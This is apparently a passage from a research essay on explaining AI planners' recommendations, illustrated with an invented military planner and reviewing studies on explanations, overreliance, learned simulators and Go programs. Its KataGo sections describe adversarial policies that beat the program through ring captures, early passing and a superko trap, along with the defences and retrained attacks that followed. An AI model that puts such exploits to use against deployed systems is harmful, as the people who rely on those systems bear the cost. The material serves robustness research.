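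Participants' impressions of the displays did not match their results. Differences in satisfaction and confidence between the displays were not significant, and the people who saw no explanation were on average the most satisfied. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the two drives first, and 26 ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most. An army that chose a planner's display by asking officers which one they liked could easily choose a less informative one.

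Participants in these experiments did not have to find a mistake. Amitai and colleagues chose the motorway partly because there is no single correct way to drive on it, so a program that prioritises speed is as legitimate as one that keeps to the right. Their results are about recognising a planner's priorities, and an officer might recognise those perfectly but still miss that the planner has underestimated the enemy.

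### When the alternative leads back to the original plan

The motorway work also revealed a technical problem with counterfactual rollouts. One way to choose which moments to show is to look for those where the program rates its best action far above another. Amitai and colleagues found that this worked badly. At such moments the program had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so after one forced deviation it steered back, and the two drives looked almost identical. They switched to choosing moments by how differently the program valued the two situations seven steps later:

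|V(*s*ₚ) − V(*s*_q)|

where *s*ₚ is the situation reached after the chosen action, *s*_q the one reached after the alternative, and V the program's own estimate of future reward. The pictures became more informative, but the selection now depends on the program's evaluation. If the program wrongly rates two very different outcomes as equal, its users may never see them. For future work the researchers suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions.

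The battalion's planner could have the same problem. Suppose an analyst forces the battalion out of the town for the first night and then lets the planner choose the remaining moves. The planner still rates the town highly, so it sends the battalion back in the morning. The simulated chance of holding the river is 69%, against 71% if the battalion stays throughout. A commander could conclude that withdrawal barely lowers the chance of holding the river, even though the planner sacrifices the battalion in both simulations.

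If the analyst forbids the battalion to return, the result still depends on what happens to the rest of the plan. The following figures are invented, apart from the 71% and 45% used earlier.

| Foil | What the rest of the brigade does | Chance of holding the river | Apparent gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion leaves for one night | Follows the original plan, and the battalion returns | 69% | 2 points |
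| Same plan without the sacrifice | Digs on a four-day timetable, though the enemy arrives on day 2 | 34% | 37 points |
| Best withdrawal the planner found | Digs first at the easiest crossings | 45% | 26 points |
| One company stays and mines the road | Follows a new plan suggested by an officer | 63% | 8 points |

To decide whether he needs a plan that sacrifices a battalion, a commander needs to compare it with the best plan that avoids the loss. Removing the sacrifice and keeping the rest of the plan unchanged only isolates what the battalion contributes to that plan. It also produces an unrealistic alternative, because the brigade's timetable depended on the time the battalion gained, and no competent commander would keep that timetable after withdrawing the battalion.

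The size of the distortion is easy to state. Let each option's shortfall be the difference between the best score it could reach in the simulator and the score on the display. Then

displayed gap = true gap + shortfall of the foil − shortfall of the recommendation

where "true" means true inside the simulator. If 71% and 45% are the best possible scores for staying and withdrawing, the rigid timetable gives the foil a shortfall of 11 points and inflates the gap from 26 to 37. Planners tend to produce this error without anyone intending it, because most of them search their favourite option more thoroughly than the rest.

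The motorway default, which uses the program's second-best action as the foil, can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A military planner may list many near-copies of one idea. If its second-best plan still leaves the battalion in the town but brings out the trucks, the display might compare 71% with 70% and omit withdrawal. Whoever chooses the foil can therefore make the same sacrifice look indispensable or trivial without falsifying a number. A contractor might prefer the 37-point comparison, and an officer who opposes the plan might prefer the 8-point one. The staff can limit this by asking, before anyone sees the result, for the best plan that avoids the loss, searched with the same effort. They can also have rival advisers attack each other's comparisons.

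### Unfamiliar rooms

A counterfactual rollout often takes a program into situations that it seldom meets when it chooses its own moves. It may play badly there, which makes the alternative look worse than it is. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, created such a case deliberately. They trained a program to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. It usually reached the goal from that room but usually failed from the room used in the test.

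Participants watched ten videos of the program and then predicted its behaviour in the unfamiliar room. They saw three possible continuations, only one of which came from the program. One of the two false continuations always reached the goal. The groups differed in the videos they had watched.

| Videos | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% |
| Runs containing the moments when the program was most certain | 14.58% |
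| Runs continued from places all over the four rooms | 36.38% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Each group had ten people answering ten questions. With about 100 answers, guessing alone would produce a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the best group's 3-point lead is no evidence that its members understood the program. The low scores are more informative, because people who had watched the program succeed in familiar surroundings did far worse than if they had guessed. Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed a program that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Anyone who believed this would naturally pick the continuation that reached the goal.

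In a second task, participants only had to say whether the program would succeed. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, and the differences were not significant.

The study's videos start the program in different situations, so despite the study's title they are not counterfactual rollouts in the sense used here. Such videos could still help a commander decide whether to trust the 45% for withdrawal. He could ask to see how the planner conducts other withdrawals, especially under conditions rare in its training. If it regularly strands units at the bridges, part of the battalion's apparent value comes from the fact that the planner handles withdrawals poorly.

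### Alternatives that would have prevented a crash

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts with a failure, such as a collision on a simulated motorway, and looks for changes to the preceding actions that would have avoided it. It favours small, late changes that would still work if the other cars behaved differently. Because these aims conflict, the method keeps several solutions. One might be to brake early, for example, and another to change lanes at the last moment.

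The method found at least one successful alternative for 89% of 247 crashes. On average, these alternatives prevented the crash in 85% of simulated variations of the traffic. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, the method found a way to save the plant in all 62 failed runs, but only for the weather recorded in each run. Under varied weather, the reported average chance of survival was 0.0. Similarly, a staff that replays a lost battle until it finds a winning change may find one that works only in that day's weather.

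Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 60 people and showed each ten crashes with explanations. One group saw a full alternative sequence, while the other saw only which action to change, not what to do instead. Participants then had to identify the action responsible for each of nine new crashes, shown without explanations, and choose a better one.

| | Saw the full alternative | Saw only the action to change |
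|---|---|---|
| Identified the action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The full alternative gave no measurable advantage, yet the people who saw it rated their explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the program. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying because it could lead people to rely on a program they do not understand. They suspect that chains of events are too hard for non-experts to learn from in this form, and they hope to repeat the test with experts. An experienced officer would know much more about withdrawals than these participants knew about the simulated car, so the experiment is worth running with officers, though we do not know what it would find.

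### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

None of these experiments measured whether people followed recommendations that were sometimes wrong, but studies of other kinds of explanation have done so. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw a program's suggestion and could then switch. When the program was wrong, they followed it about a third of the time. When they were wrong and the program was right, they switched only about half the time. Written explanations were most convincing to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the suggestion was correct.

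*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates these two kinds of error more clearly. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice or overriding incorrect advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The improvement came from people accepting correct advice more often. The paper warns against treating this improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

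An overall success rate can hide a serious loss of judgement, as another invented case shows. A planner recommends 100 sacrifices, of which 80 are sound. Without a display, commanders accept 60 of the sound ones and reject 10 of the unsound ones, making 70 correct decisions. With a display, they accept 76 sound ones and reject 4 unsound ones, making 80 correct decisions, but the number of units lost for nothing rises from 10 to 16. Whether the display is worth using depends on how much worse it is to waste a unit than to miss an opportunity, which the overall rate doesn't take into account.

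Explanations can improve people's understanding of a program without making them rely on it less. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations that used ranges of values improved participants' understanding of a price-prediction program more than explanations with single values did. Participants who saw the ranges also relied on the program more often than a control group did. Even when the researchers hid part of the information, people in every group relied on the program in more than half of the trials. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which some explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and others improved understanding without changing reliance.

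That review also mentions that people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgement. A recommendation to abandon 600 soldiers will be far from most commanders' first judgement, so without any display they might reject even a sound sacrifice. A vivid line and a 26-point gap could overcome this reluctance, but they would do so equally well for an unsound plan with the same numbers on the screen.

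Some interventions seem to make people more critical. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that people rely less on bad advice when the procedure makes them deliberate or makes checking more worthwhile, although they tend to like the deliberation less. In one experiment with a chatbot, showing sources helped people reject incorrect answers. But explanations and sources also made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. If displayed lines have the same effect, they could discourage the commander from naming another foil.

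These findings come mostly from written explanations and single answers, and a predicted campaign may work differently. Staff can check some steps of a campaign more easily than others, so the benefit of the display should depend on where the error lies. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a planner's recommendations: a doubled digging rate, a missing enemy reply, an inflated score on day 4 or a badly played foil. Half of the officers would see the line and the paired comparison, and half only the recommendation. If officers without the display reject 40% of the unsound plans, the study would need about 95 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the 5% significance level. The doubled digging rate should be the easiest error to catch, because the chief engineer knows the right figure. In the strategy game Tug of War, experts inspecting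 a search tree could likewise see that its predictions were wrong.

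## Tug of War, where a learned simulator's errors were visible

Chess programs can build their simulator from the rules of chess, but a military planner may have to learn much of its simulator from data. Lam and colleagues studied a program that had learned to predict a war game, Tug of War. Its search tree described every predicted situation in terms a person could read, so the researchers could test the rules claim directly by checking whether those situations were possible.

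### A war game with two lanes

Lam and colleagues built Tug of War on the engine of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The map has an upper and a lower lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. A wave of troops sets out every 30 seconds. Before each wave, both players pick a lane and buy buildings there, and every building then adds one unit to each wave. The units march and fight without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the owner of the weakest one loses.

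Tug of War involves small sacrifices. A player saving for a pylon, a building that raises income, has fewer troops in the meantime and may permanently lose base health. The program looks only two waves ahead, or one minute in a game of up to 20 minutes, so most of the return on a pylon can appear only in the score at the end of the program's line.

The program has three learned parts. Its transition model, the simulator, uses the current situation and both players' purchases to predict the situation 30 seconds later. The action ranker orders the possible purchases, sometimes tens of thousands, by estimated quality. The evaluation function estimates the chance of winning, broken down by which base falls. Lam and colleagues took the ranker and the evaluation function from the same neural network, which had learned by playing against earlier programs for two days. A single misjudgement in that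 network can therefore keep a good purchase out of the search and distort the scores of the remaining purchases.

For the first wave, the search considers 20 purchases of its own and 10 by the enemy, which makes 200 combinations. After each combination, it considers 5 more purchases of its own and 3 by the enemy, which makes 15 combinations. A full tree therefore contains 200 + 200 × 15 = 3,200 predicted steps, and minimax uses the scores of the 3,000 final situations to choose a purchase.

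Each predicted situation includes the health of the bases, the buildings, and the number of troops of each type in each lane's four sections. The transition model predicts a single outcome, although chance affects the fighting. Lam and colleagues found this good enough for strong play, but a commander considering a sacrifice would also want to know how bad the outcome could get.

### Four hours with the search trees

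The interface replayed a finished game, and users could pause it before any wave to see the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases. In the tree view, they could start from the principal variation, then open the next-best purchase at any point or follow a branch to its end. For example, they could put a line with an 88.8% estimate next to the line for the fourth-best purchase, estimated at 84.0%, and compare the situations in each.

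Five people used it: three of the system's main software developers and two of the designers of the program and its learning methods. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions. They collected 13 games the program had lost, because errors had probably contributed to the defeats. They learned little from the early waves, where almost every purchase had a similar estimate, so they concentrated on moments just before the estimated chance of winning dropped sharply and moments when the estimates differed visibly between purchases.

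Damage in Tug of War is permanent, but in one tree a base with almost no health left had gained some by the next wave. This kind of error matters for sacrifices because letting the enemy damage a base seems to do little lasting harm if the simulator predicts that the base will recover.

In another tree, the program predicted two enemy immortals in the lower lane although the enemy had no building that produces them. The group suspected that the program had seen too few immortals there to learn the connection between the building and the unit.

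The group also compared two branches in which both players bought buildings only in the upper lane. The lower lane should have been identical in both, but the predicted number of marines there differed. This kind of error undermines a paired comparison because part of the difference between the two futures has nothing to do with the choice. In the planner's case, the equivalent error would be a prediction that leaving the battalion in the town changes the number of trucks at a distant port.

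In the fourth error, the search continued past a defeat. The simulator predicted that one of the program's bases would have about zero health, which should have ended the game. But the search added another wave, and the evaluation function gave the program some chance of winning from that impossible situation. Minimax carried the score back to the first move, so a line that led to defeat ranked above an arguably better one. Lam and colleagues note that the search procedure may be at fault, since it could have treated a health of almost zero as zero.

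They found a fifth error in the evaluation function. Two nearly identical lines led to nearly identical situations, but the function predicted a win through the upper base in one and through the lower base in the other. The two predictions can hardly both be right, but the game's rules don't determine which one is.

### Counting impossible predictions

Once the group had described an error in general terms, they could write a script to look for it. They ran one on all the trees from six lost games. In four of those games, the program had predicted a rise in base health, sometimes of more than 10%, shortly before it lost.

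Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Beyond Value*. They stored the search trees in a database and let users write rules as queries. They tried the method themselves on a single lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted steps.

| Impossible prediction | Cases found |
|---|---|
| The enemy's upper base regains health | 26,540 |
| A base is damaged although the opponent has no buildings | 6,311 |
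| The program's own upper base regains health | 2,403 |
| Immortals appear without a building that produces them | 663 |
| Banelings appear without a building that produces them | 2 |

About a quarter of predicted steps broke the rule about the enemy's upper base. The contrast between immortals and banelings fits the group's earlier suspicion, because the program rarely buys immortals and often buys banelings. A military planner that had seldom seen anyone abandon a battalion might make more mistakes about that decision than about routine ones.

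These counts do not show that the errors lost the game. A violation changes the recommendation only if it changes which purchase scores best, and a small one may not. For example, one screen in the study shows a base going from 1,991 to 1,994 points out of 2,000. The program won 80% to 90% of its games against programs that play without a search. If the researchers had counted the same violations in won games, they could have seen whether lost games contained more.

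Users can test the evaluation function with some of the rules even if nobody knows the right score. For example, if a user swaps the two lanes, the estimated chances of winning in each lane should swap too. Analysts could test the battalion's planner in a similar way by exchanging the labels of two identical enemy regiments. If the 71% changed, they would know the calculation had an error.

### Why readable states and known rules helped

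The group could find errors without knowing what would have happened in a branch that nobody played, because a prediction that a base regains health is wrong in every branch, including the foil's. This is a big advantage over tests that require the true outcome of each alternative, which an army can rarely supply.

A staff could write similar rules for the battalion before seeing any plan. For example, dead soldiers cannot return to duty, trucks cannot cross a destroyed bridge, and a unit's fuel cannot increase without a delivery. A computer could check these rules in every branch of the tree, which would be far too large for the staff to read.

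However, a prediction can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. The planner predicts that the battalion will hold the town until the evening of day 3. If the battalion would actually hold for only one day, no check of this kind would reveal the error, because both outcomes are possible. The checks also cannot find anything in branches that the search never opened. In Tug of War, the ranker gives the search ten enemy purchases to consider for the first wave, so a dangerous eleventh would not appear in the tree.

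The group's way of finding errors would also be less useful to a commander deciding whether to leave the battalion behind. The group knew that the program had lost and saw its estimate collapse as the game went on, but the commander has to decide before he has either clue. He could look for large differences between options in the current tree, but a sound sacrifice produces those as well.

The 2021 study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these errors the same five people would have found from replays alone. They had also built the system, so they had a good idea of where it might fail. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) consider displays of a planner's algorithm useful mainly to people who debug or design it. They write that end users usually get more from explanations based on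 the description of the problem, such as its actions and costs.

*Beyond Value* partly answers the objection about the users. Seven graduate students who had taken a course on this kind of learning, but had never seen the game, wrote 126 rules after a 30-minute tutorial. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described what usually happens, and 16 were wrong. About one in eight would therefore have raised false alarms. The study shows that outsiders can write useful checks after brief training, but it did not test whether they would reject bad recommendations. Officers would know far more about withdrawals than the students knew about Tug of War, though probably less about search trees.

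### A tree of unreadable situations

None of these checks would work if the simulator did not predict base health or troop numbers at all. MuZero, a DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, searches a tree much as AlphaZero does, but it has to learn its own simulator. The search uses three functions:

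*s*₀ = *h*(*o*)

(*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

(*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ)

The function *h* turns what the program observes, *o*, into an internal code *s*₀, a large set of numbers. For each imagined action *a*ₖ, the function *g* produces the next code and an immediate reward *r*ₖ. The function *f* computes from that code the probabilities of the next moves, *p*ₖ, and the value of the situation, *v*ₖ.

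During training, the developers compare the rewards, moves and values predicted up to five steps ahead with what happened in real play and with the results of searches run during that play. They do not require the codes to represent the board, and they write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

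A chess player could still read MuZero's principal variation, because the moves and the rules of chess together determine every position. Military moves do not determine their results in this way, so the commander would read only that the battalion stays, two regiments attack and the chance of holding the river is 71%. The line would not include the fall of the town on day 3 or the 500 casualties, because the planner would not have represented either in a readable form. Analysts could still compare many of the planner's scores with actual results, but the chief engineer would have no digging rate to check.

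Unreadable codes also make it harder to decide what counts as an error. MuZero's search enforces legal moves only at the current position and can continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the final result. The extra moves that misled the Tug of War program therefore do no harm in MuZero as long as it still values a lost game as a loss.

### What learned simulators get right

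*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such models predict rewards. The researchers trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. From many situations, they tried every sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the task, and compared the predicted total reward with the true one. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. It also grew with the number of steps, even when the actions were ones MuZero was likely to choose.

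The researchers then removed the learned preferences that steer the search towards familiar actions. Without them, the learned simulator failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. The preferences therefore protect MuZero from its simulator's errors by keeping the search where predictions are better.

This is a problem for justifying unusual sacrifices. If the planner has rarely left a battalion behind, its search may not consider doing so, and if it does, the predicted gain is less reliable than usual. If the planner nearly always leaves a rear guard, the less reliable prediction is the one for withdrawal, the alternative to which the sacrifice is compared. He et al. caution that other kinds of learned model may behave differently, especially those trained partly to reconstruct what the program observes.

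### Turning the codes into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that translates an internal code into something a person can look at. They did this for Go on a small board, Gomoku (a game of five in a row) and three Atari games. The versions with a decoder played somewhat better than those without one in Go, Gomoku and Ms. Pacman, and only slightly worse in Breakout and Pong.

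In the two board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few predicted steps but were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, particularly for small moving objects. They were also worse in situations unlike those seen late in training.

Guei and colleagues used the decoder to inspect a search tree in Gomoku. The tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and a position in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The pictures of such positions were blurry, but the values still favoured Black. In tests on 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so an impossible situation in a tree does not prove that the decision was bad.

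The researchers also found that in Go and Gomoku, averaging over many predicted positions cancelled part of the error, and larger searches improved play. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. A longer search can therefore make a recommendation worse when the simulator is poor.

Blur can come from the decoder as well as from the simulator. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even on the current screen, which required no prediction, so a ball missing from a predicted screen isn't evidence that the simulator was wrong. *LePlanner* (2026) explicitly addresses this problem in a controller that plans with codes of 192 numbers. Its decoder shows the imagined future next to what actually happened. In a task with two rooms, the decoder reproduced new images almost perfectly, so faults in its pictures of the future point to the simulator.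 In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the decoder was much weaker, so a blurred picture might not be the simulator's fault.

*LePlanner* trained the decoder after the controller, and no decision depends on it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) also adds a separate decoder, because the models it tests predict codes and cannot generate images. These pictures support the record claim only indirectly. The planner chose its action from the codes, and a decoder trained on real images might turn an impossible code into a plausible scene, in which case a staff that applied its rules to the pictures would miss the error.

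*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses decoded pictures for a different purpose, to show what the world would have had to look like for the program to choose the action the user wanted. The researchers trained a second model that runs backwards, from a later situation to an earlier one, and tested it on 70 people. The participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and had to work out what had changed. Those who also saw the generated pictures understood the robot's behaviour significantly better. For the battalion, such a method might show that the planner would recommend withdrawal if the reserve brigade were one day away instead of three, and the staff could judge whether that made sense. But the participants were looking for changes in the robot's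 world, and the study did not test whether they would notice a mistake in its simulator.

### Simulators written as program code

Researchers can avoid the translation problem by making the simulator readable from the start. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a game's written rules and some sample games into a Python program, which a planner then used to search for moves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that people can inspect, rerun and verify this code independently of the language model that wrote it. With a programmer's help, an officer could look up the rule that decides how long a battalion holds a town.

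But a reader may not notice that a simulator is missing a rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small war game with a tiebreak based on the material each side has left when the game reaches its length limit. This rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent programs. A simulator without the rule passed a test on random games with no errors. The program that planned with this simulator won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match. The omission matters for sacrifices because a planner whose simulator lacks the tiebreak has less reason to save its material.

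Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm as

danger = *c* × (1 − *p*)ᴺ

where *c* is the loss in win rate caused by the missing rule, *p* the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N the number of random games in the test. At *p* = 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time, and a test of 200 games less than 1% of the time. If the rule came up in only one random game in a thousand, 200 games would miss it about 82% of the time. Extra examples did not repair the simulators, because the language models encoded the rules they were given but failed to work out the missing one.

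Better-chosen test games can help expose a simulator's errors. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín built a faulty simulator for a game with hidden information. It passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, then lost every match. When he replaced one of the 2,000 games with one played by a trusted planner, the simulator made four errors and failed the test. Analysts testing the battalion's simulator could include operations in which competent commanders gave up a unit to gain time, even if such operations are rare in their records.

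## KataGo, where the rules were right and the evaluation wrong

Go has few enough rules that programmers can write them all down, so a Go program does not have to rely on an incomplete simulator, as Aguilar Martín's did. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, applies the rules exactly, so every position in its search tree is the one that the preceding moves would produce. Yet it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat, because its evaluation function badly misjudges one kind of position.

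Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both.

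To exploit KataGo's weakness, the opponent first places a small group in an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Unless KataGo connects the ring to safety, gives it two eyes or captures some of the stones around it, the opponent fills the ring's liberties and captures all of it. Human players see the danger by counting the liberties of the ring and of the groups that enclose it.

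David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the mistake in a forum discussion, *Go has been un-solved*. In each layer of the network, a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours, so a simple way to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a total of three from the east and touches one more liberty passes four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. The network might then judge a ring with six liberties to be as safe as a group with twelve. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to push the network towards a better method.

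### An attacker that plays badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They had not set out to find rings. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

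The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against the defended version, which led to the ring attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Defended | 1,048 | 100% |
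| 4,096 | Defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates rest on only 50 games each, so their standard errors are 5 to 6 percentage points. *Cyclic attack*, a collection of the project's games, includes six wins against the ten-million-visit version, all by wide margins (89.5 to 167.5 points).

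The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a novice's rating. People can use its strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on that server, a version of KataGo. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

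### A 99% chance of winning

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's summary, KataGo can keep giving itself a high chance of winning many moves after its loss has become irreversible.

Wang and colleagues annotate one game in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began to build the inner group on move 20, and from move 74 it gradually surrounded KataGo's ring of stones. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and could not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

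A line displayed just before move 189 would probably have shown ordinary moves and ended with the ring still on the board. KataGo scores the game as lost after the capture, so a line that included the capture would hardly have scored near 99%. Every move in such a line is legal and every position follows correctly from the one before, so a reader who checked them all would find nothing wrong.

The mistaken evaluation also affects the claims about replies and comparison. KataGo uses it to rank the opponent's moves, so the line may leave out the most dangerous reply. If the ring appears safe without further defense, a move that saves it seems to waste a turn and scores lower than one that gains a few points elsewhere. The minimax guarantee would not help because it depends on correct scores.

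The battalion's planner could make a similar mistake. Its evaluation function might score each brigade on the river line separately and credit both with the same artillery, which can support only one of them at a time. Even if everything up to day 4 happened as predicted, the 71% would count the same guns twice, and the planner would have given up 500 soldiers to reach a position weaker than its score indicates.

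### Two stones for nothing

KataGo also makes literal sacrifices that are unsound. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that induces KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo would then need to recapture one, but Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The delay lets the adversary complete a second eye and save a group that should have died. Tseng and colleagues point out that giving away the stones would not benefit KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids.

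*Positional adversarial training*, the project's commentary on these games, follows one game from the start. KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 344 the same kind of offer brought a dead group back to life, and at move 366 another decided the game. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

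The commentary also describes a game with a more reasonable sacrifice. Pelrine was playing against a version of KataGo trained to resist ring attacks, and threatened to cut off some stones trailing from the ring. KataGo would have lost the whole ring if it had connected them, so it reasonably let him capture them. It would still have had a considerable lead if it had used its next move to capture part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. The decisive mistake came after the sacrifice, though someone judging by the result might blame the sacrifice itself.

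### Who could have noticed

According to Wang and colleagues, a person who has played Go for a few months might find the moves that save the ring. The display would show all the necessary information, since anyone who knows the rules can count liberties. But readers who see a score of 99% have little reason to count them. An officer could find the artillery error just as easily by adding up the guns, provided the planner listed them and someone thought to ask.

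The two stones should arouse suspicion sooner, because a reader can see in the line that KataGo loses them and gets nothing in return. With the ring, KataGo gives up nothing visible until it is too late, so nobody would think to ask what the loss was for.

Another clue was that the adversary played so badly at the start that KataGo soon had a large lead. An enemy who concedes that much may be incompetent, or may be working towards something the score misses. When a planner predicts easy success against an enemy who is behaving strangely, the commander should have someone check for the second possibility before relying on the score.

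Checking KataGo's evaluation with a similar program would not have helped. Wu tried three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions, and all of them badly misjudged the rings. The adversary's own evaluation was more useful. In 250 games with the earlier passing trick, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, although it won only three games. The adversary's estimate of its own chance was 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. An evaluator trained on a planner's defeats can therefore be much more informative than another planner trained in a similar way.

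Analysts can also edit a position slightly and see whether the score changes more than it should. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. The change was worth at most one point and left the same groups alive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A program could try thousands of these edits. An expert would still have to judge which large changes in score were justified, because in some positions a single stone does decide the game.

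### What more search repaired

Search can correct the evaluation once it reaches positions where the ring has been captured. Before that, the network rates the ring as safe and tends to direct the search elsewhere. As in AlphaZero, averaging then dilutes the few bad results the search finds. In an invented example, if 40 of 4,096 examined positions show the captured ring and score 1%, while the rest score 99%, the average is still 98%.

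Wang and colleagues tested how much additional search would help. Their expert picked the last position KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. They then let KataGo search those positions for longer. An inconclusive move, such as a threat the opponent must answer, only postpones the decision.

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
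|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Searching about 300 times as much corrected eight of the ten mistakes, though progress was not always steady. In one position, KataGo found the winning move with 50,000 visits but preferred an inconclusive one with 100,000.

These games came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits per move. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took longer to close. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in a sample of the older games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion.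 It still chose a losing move in all five.

The battalion's planner could run its rollouts to day 14, when the ten days on the river end, instead of scoring the situation on day 4. The simulated fighting would then replace the evaluation function's estimate, and the double-counted guns might no longer matter. But the planner would have to rely on its simulator for ten more days, and errors like those in Tug of War could accumulate, whereas the rules of Go remain exact however far the search goes.

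### New defences and new attacks

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%. The resulting versions learned to beat the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against one of them when that version used search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them in a different part of the board.

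Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. In one, a program trained for nine rounds, each against a new attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did.

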